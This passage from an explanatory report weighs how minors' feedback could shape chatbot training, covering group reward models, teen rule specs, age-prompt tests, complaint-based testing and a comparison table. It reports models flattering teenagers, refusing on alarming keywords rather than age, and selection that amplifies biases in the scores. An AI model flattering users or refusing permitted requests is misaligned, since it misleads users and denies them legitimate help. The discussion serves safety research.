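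MaxMin-RLHF can also serve small groups poorly. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested it on film reviews, with a majority that liked positive reviews and a minority that liked concise ones. The minority had to make up about 20% of the population before the method served it roughly as well as the majority. American teenagers are estimated to make up less than about 10% of frequent chatbot users.

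The likely error in a group's reward model shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of ratings from that group. A reward model trained on 9% of the ratings could therefore have an error about 3.3 times as large as one trained on all of them. Mukherjee and colleagues reduce this problem by using everyone's ratings to learn the traits that all groups share, and the group's own ratings to learn only how important each trait is to that group. Their method beat MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20% in win rate.

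Zhao and colleagues train specialised reward models and then teach a single model to reproduce the score gaps of whichever specialist fits each rater. On the DSP dataset, this model predicted 74.5% of the minority groups' choices and 78.7% of the majority's. The method helped the minorities and barely reduced accuracy for the majority. The finished model uses an ID and examples of the user's past choices, and doesn't require the user's group. A company would therefore need a teenager's history instead of her age, which is hardly better for her privacy. The groups in these experiments differed in taste, and the researchers didn't test age.

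Predicting teenagers' ratings more accurately doesn't guarantee better advice. Since adolescents favoured a warm chatbot even more than parents did, a chatbot trained only on adolescents' ratings might become warmer than a general model, even for users who already rely on it too much.

A company can write rules that set different behaviour for teenagers without using any minors' ratings, though the model still has to apply them. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, based on developmental science and expert advice. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* says safeguards based on these principles are on by default.

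Telling a model that a user is a teenager doesn't reliably make its answers suitable. Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, told six models that the user was a teenager, then asked for film and television recommendations or for help with things like buying e-cigarettes. All six gave unsuitable answers more often to the innocent-sounding film and television requests. Qwen3.5-27B made no mistakes on requests about substances or sex, but 80% of its film and television answers were unsuitable, often because it recommended titles meant for adults. The rate of unsuitable answers differed between the two kinds of request by 54 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and 48 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

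When the researchers added a word such as "explicit" to the film requests, most of the models became more careful, largely by refusing. The models seem to have reacted more to alarming words than to the user's age. An AI judge decided which films were unsuitable, and some parents would let a 16-year-old watch films it rejected, so the true failure rates may be lower. The same bias could affect personal advice, where a request for help with a friendship may contain no alarming words.

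### Complaints as tests

A developer can learn from a minor's thumbs-down without using it as a reward in training. Staff can group complaints by subject, investigate what went wrong, and write test conversations with invented details. If a new version of the model fails the tests, they can correct it using written rules or adult annotators' judgments. The main drawback is the staff time required, and someone may have to read part of a teenager's conversation.

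Users' complaints are a good place to look for a model's faults. Liu and colleagues found that most negative feedback in real chats followed an unsatisfying answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that AI judges miss information that users supply.

Tests can reveal large differences between models. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found that seven leading models failed on between 2% and 58% of the 500 prompts in *CAREBench*, which cover 12 kinds of risk, including emotional dependence and grooming. AI models wrote the prompts, and adult specialists checked those in the relevant categories for realism, so teenagers' complaints could add problems missing from the prompts. Better tests would also fill a gap in the research, because most of the protections for young people in the 100 studies that Saha and colleagues reviewed were only proposals, and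 very few had been evaluated.

Complaints are a poor way to detect flattery, because a girl who enjoys hearing that her friend is to blame won't press thumbs-down. Some complaints are also about correct refusals, and treating those refusals as faults would make the chatbot less safe.

Test results can act as a reward if a developer uses them to choose between versions of a model. Shapira and colleagues prove that repeatedly picking the highest-scoring of several answers can amplify a bias in the scores, much as reinforcement learning does. Similarly, a developer that builds 20 versions and launches the one teenagers complain about least rewards whatever they didn't complain about. The developer can reduce this risk by setting the pass mark for each test before seeing the results.

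### How the proposals compare

A developer can combine these proposals. For example, it could leave minors' everyday ratings out of the reward but still consult a youth panel and investigate complaints. The table describes each proposal separately and splits two of them because their versions have different effects.

| Approach | Privacy | Influence on adults' answers | Benefit to teenagers | Dependence on knowing age |
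|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude all minors' data | Strong, if the company also stops keeping the data for training | None, except from minors it mistakes for adults | Protects their data, but adults decide what good advice is | High |
| Give minors' ratings less weight | Weak, because the company still uses their data | Reduced, but possibly large on narrow subjects | Small, because the model learns less about what they want | High |
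| Check whether agreement was warranted | Weak, because a model also has to analyse the chat | Some, with less flattery for everyone | Potentially large, if the check is accurate | Low |
| Recruit a youth panel | Strong, if the panel judges invented conversations | The developer can choose how much | Potentially large, if the developer acts on the advice | Low for ordinary users, because panellists give their age |
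| Train a reward model for teenagers | Weak, because it needs many minors' ratings | None if it trains only a separate chatbot | Uncertain, because it may reward warmth or flattery more | High, in training and in use |
| Write separate rules for teenagers | Strong for chats and ratings, though age checks may need other data | None, except for adults it mistakes for minors | Good where the model applies the rules reliably | High in use |
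| Use complaints only for tests | Moderate, because staff may read part of a chat | Small, through faults fixed for everyone | Good for faults they notice, poor for flattery they enjoy | Low |
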